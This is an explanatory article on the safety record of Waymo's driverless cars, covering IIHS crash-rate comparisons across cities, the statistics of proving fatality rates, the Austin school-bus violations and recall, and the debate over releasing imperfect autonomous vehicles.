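After filtering, driverless Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That rate is 68% lower (95% interval 60–75%). Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars, but most of those were trivial. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles and make Waymo look almost twice as bad as human drivers, who seldom report minor damage.

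Judging written descriptions is subjective, and many were short or partly blacked out. The researchers counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars, which makes their estimate more cautious. They also checked their judgements against signs that police had been involved, which appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

The IIHS study found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Driverless cars often travel empty, which explains part of this reduction but not the drop in crashes themselves. Of the 64 cars, 31 had nobody inside who could be hurt. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, are also lower. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

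The evidence is weaker for some kinds of crash. IIHS counted three collisions with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Waymo's larger dataset contains nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

### Differences between cities

IIHS found large differences between the four areas where Waymo's cars drove without a human driver during the study. The crash counts determine the intervals for individual cities.

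| Area | Waymo crashes | Miles (millions) | Compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 76% fewer | 66–84% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 35% fewer | 4–58% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 71% fewer | 37–89% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3% more | 87% fewer to 3.7 times as many |

The Austin result is almost meaningless, because one fewer crash would have halved the rate. The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the weak result in San Francisco. IIHS compared Waymo's taxis, which mostly worked within the dense city itself, with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. IIHS put the human rate of injury crashes in that area at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, which is weighted towards the streets its taxis use and corrected for unreported crashes, is 6.71 per million miles.

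The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in that gap, and most of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco when measured against its own benchmark, compared with 76% fewer in the IIHS study. Both methods show a benefit, but its exact size depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with.

None of these results covers freeways, and they provide little evidence about other companies, which don't publish enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. This requires no mileage data, so it includes every company that reports to the US regulator, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

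IIHS considers the federal data inadequate for continuous monitoring. Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its mileage by month and place, and that the regulator mark one definitive record for each crash. They also consider their own method unsustainable, because researchers cannot keep reading every crash description as fleets grow.

### What 275 million miles would show

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. At the end of June, Waymo's cars were within 4 million miles of that distance. They drive more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), so they will have passed it in early July. Passing it does not settle whether they are deadlier than human drivers, for several reasons.

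The calculation assumes no deaths. IIHS found no fatal crash involving any company's driverless cars in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, but at least two fatal crashes have involved Waymo vehicles since. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a stopped Waymo. Another vehicle then hit the rider, who died.

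In both cases, the Waymo had stopped before someone else ran into it. But national death rates include deaths regardless of who was at fault, so a fair comparison has to include both crashes. With two deaths, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 580 million miles. Waymo's figures to June 2026 contain three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal. The figures leave out freeways and cases for which the company could not obtain a police report.

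The human baseline also has to cover the same kinds of roads and count the same thing as the fleet's data. Kalra and Paddock used 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a national average that includes freeways and country roads. That figure counts deaths, whereas a fleet operator counts how many of its vehicles were in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, there is one death but two vehicles are involved. In the areas that IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, excluding freeways.

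At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly, they would still be involved in two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. The record is encouraging, but it falls short of the usual 95% standard. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The absence of deaths in the IIHS study is even weaker evidence, because human drivers would cover those 50 million miles without a fatal crash about one time in three.

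Finally, the calculation assumes one unchanged system, but Waymo's total combines many software versions and several generations of hardware. Nearly a fifth of the miles date from April to June 2026, so the newest version has driven only a small part of the total. The older miles are evidence of its safety only to the extent that there is reason to believe it is no less safe than earlier versions.

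### School buses in Austin

In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In November, the Austin school district told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of these violations came after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem.

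In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles through a software update. The district reported further violations after the update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

Through June 2026, Waymo had about 11 injury crashes in Austin, 84% fewer than the roughly 68 in its human benchmark, and none involved a serious injury. These figures don't include the 19 school-bus violations because nobody was hurt in them. If one had injured a child, the number of injury crashes would have risen from 11 to 12.

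A comparison with human drivers might not have revealed the problem either. People in the US illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, according to estimates based on counts by bus drivers, so Waymo's rate might not have looked unusual. But different people commit those violations for different reasons, while Waymo's cars run the same software. If one car misjudges a certain kind of stop, it is likely to repeat the mistake, and the other cars are likely to make it too.

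Waymo's release criteria already include an appropriate measure, the success rate per encounter for the most important traffic rules. Either the tests missed the situations in which the cars failed, or the target success rate was low enough to allow those failures. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the target is not public.

The same measure shows how much evidence a repair needs. If Waymo's cars in Austin met 50 stopped school buses each school day, showing that they break the rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters would take 60 school days without a violation, or about three months. A developer that declares the problem solved after one school week without a violation has seen only 250 encounters, too few to rule out a violation rate of 1.2%.

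### The cost of waiting

In the 2017 RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves argue that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in almost all of their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

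As a simplified example, suppose driverless cars take over a share of traffic in which human drivers would cause 10,000 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 1,000 lives a year from the start. If developers need 15 years to make them 90% safer, waiting for that improvement would mean 15,000 more deaths and would not make the safer cars arrive any sooner.

The conclusion depends on early release not slowing progress. If a scandal over the early cars delayed the better ones by two years, early release would have saved 17,000 lives by year 17, while waiting would have saved 18,000. Kalra and Groves expect early release to speed up progress instead, because cars improve with experience on the road. There is some evidence for both effects. Waymo has improved its cars while operating them, but Teoh and colleagues note that one crash in 2018 and another in 2023 were enough to damage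 public confidence and shut down the programmes of Uber and Cruise.

Nobody can verify a 10% reduction in deaths before release, because the test would take billions of miles of driving. A regulator who follows Kalra and Groves therefore has to rely on less direct evidence, such as simulations, injury rates and the safety case. Waymo's reduction in serious injuries is much larger than 10%, which makes that risk easier to accept for its cars than for those of a company that publishes no mileage.

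Koopman objects to treating a favourable average as proof of safety. He doubts that anyone has enough miles to compare death rates. He and Widen also argue that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver. Someone who drives past a school bus while children are crossing cannot use 20 years without a crash as a defence. On this view, Waymo had to fix the school-bus problem whatever its injury rate.

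The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kalra and Groves address whether to release the cars at all, while Koopman's argument also applies to how a company must treat a known fault after release. A regulator can keep a fleet on the road and restrict it where it is failing. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pick-up and drop-off hours, and Waymo refused.

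Such a pause would also have carried risks. From 2025 to mid-2026, Waymo averaged about 260,000 miles a week in Austin. If half of that fell within the school-bus hours, a ten-week pause would have removed 1.3 million miles. If human drivers had covered those miles instead, then by Waymo's own figures there would have been three or four more injury crashes, and about a one-in-five chance of one with a serious injury. The district would have had to weigh that against the danger to children from cars that were still passing stopped buses.
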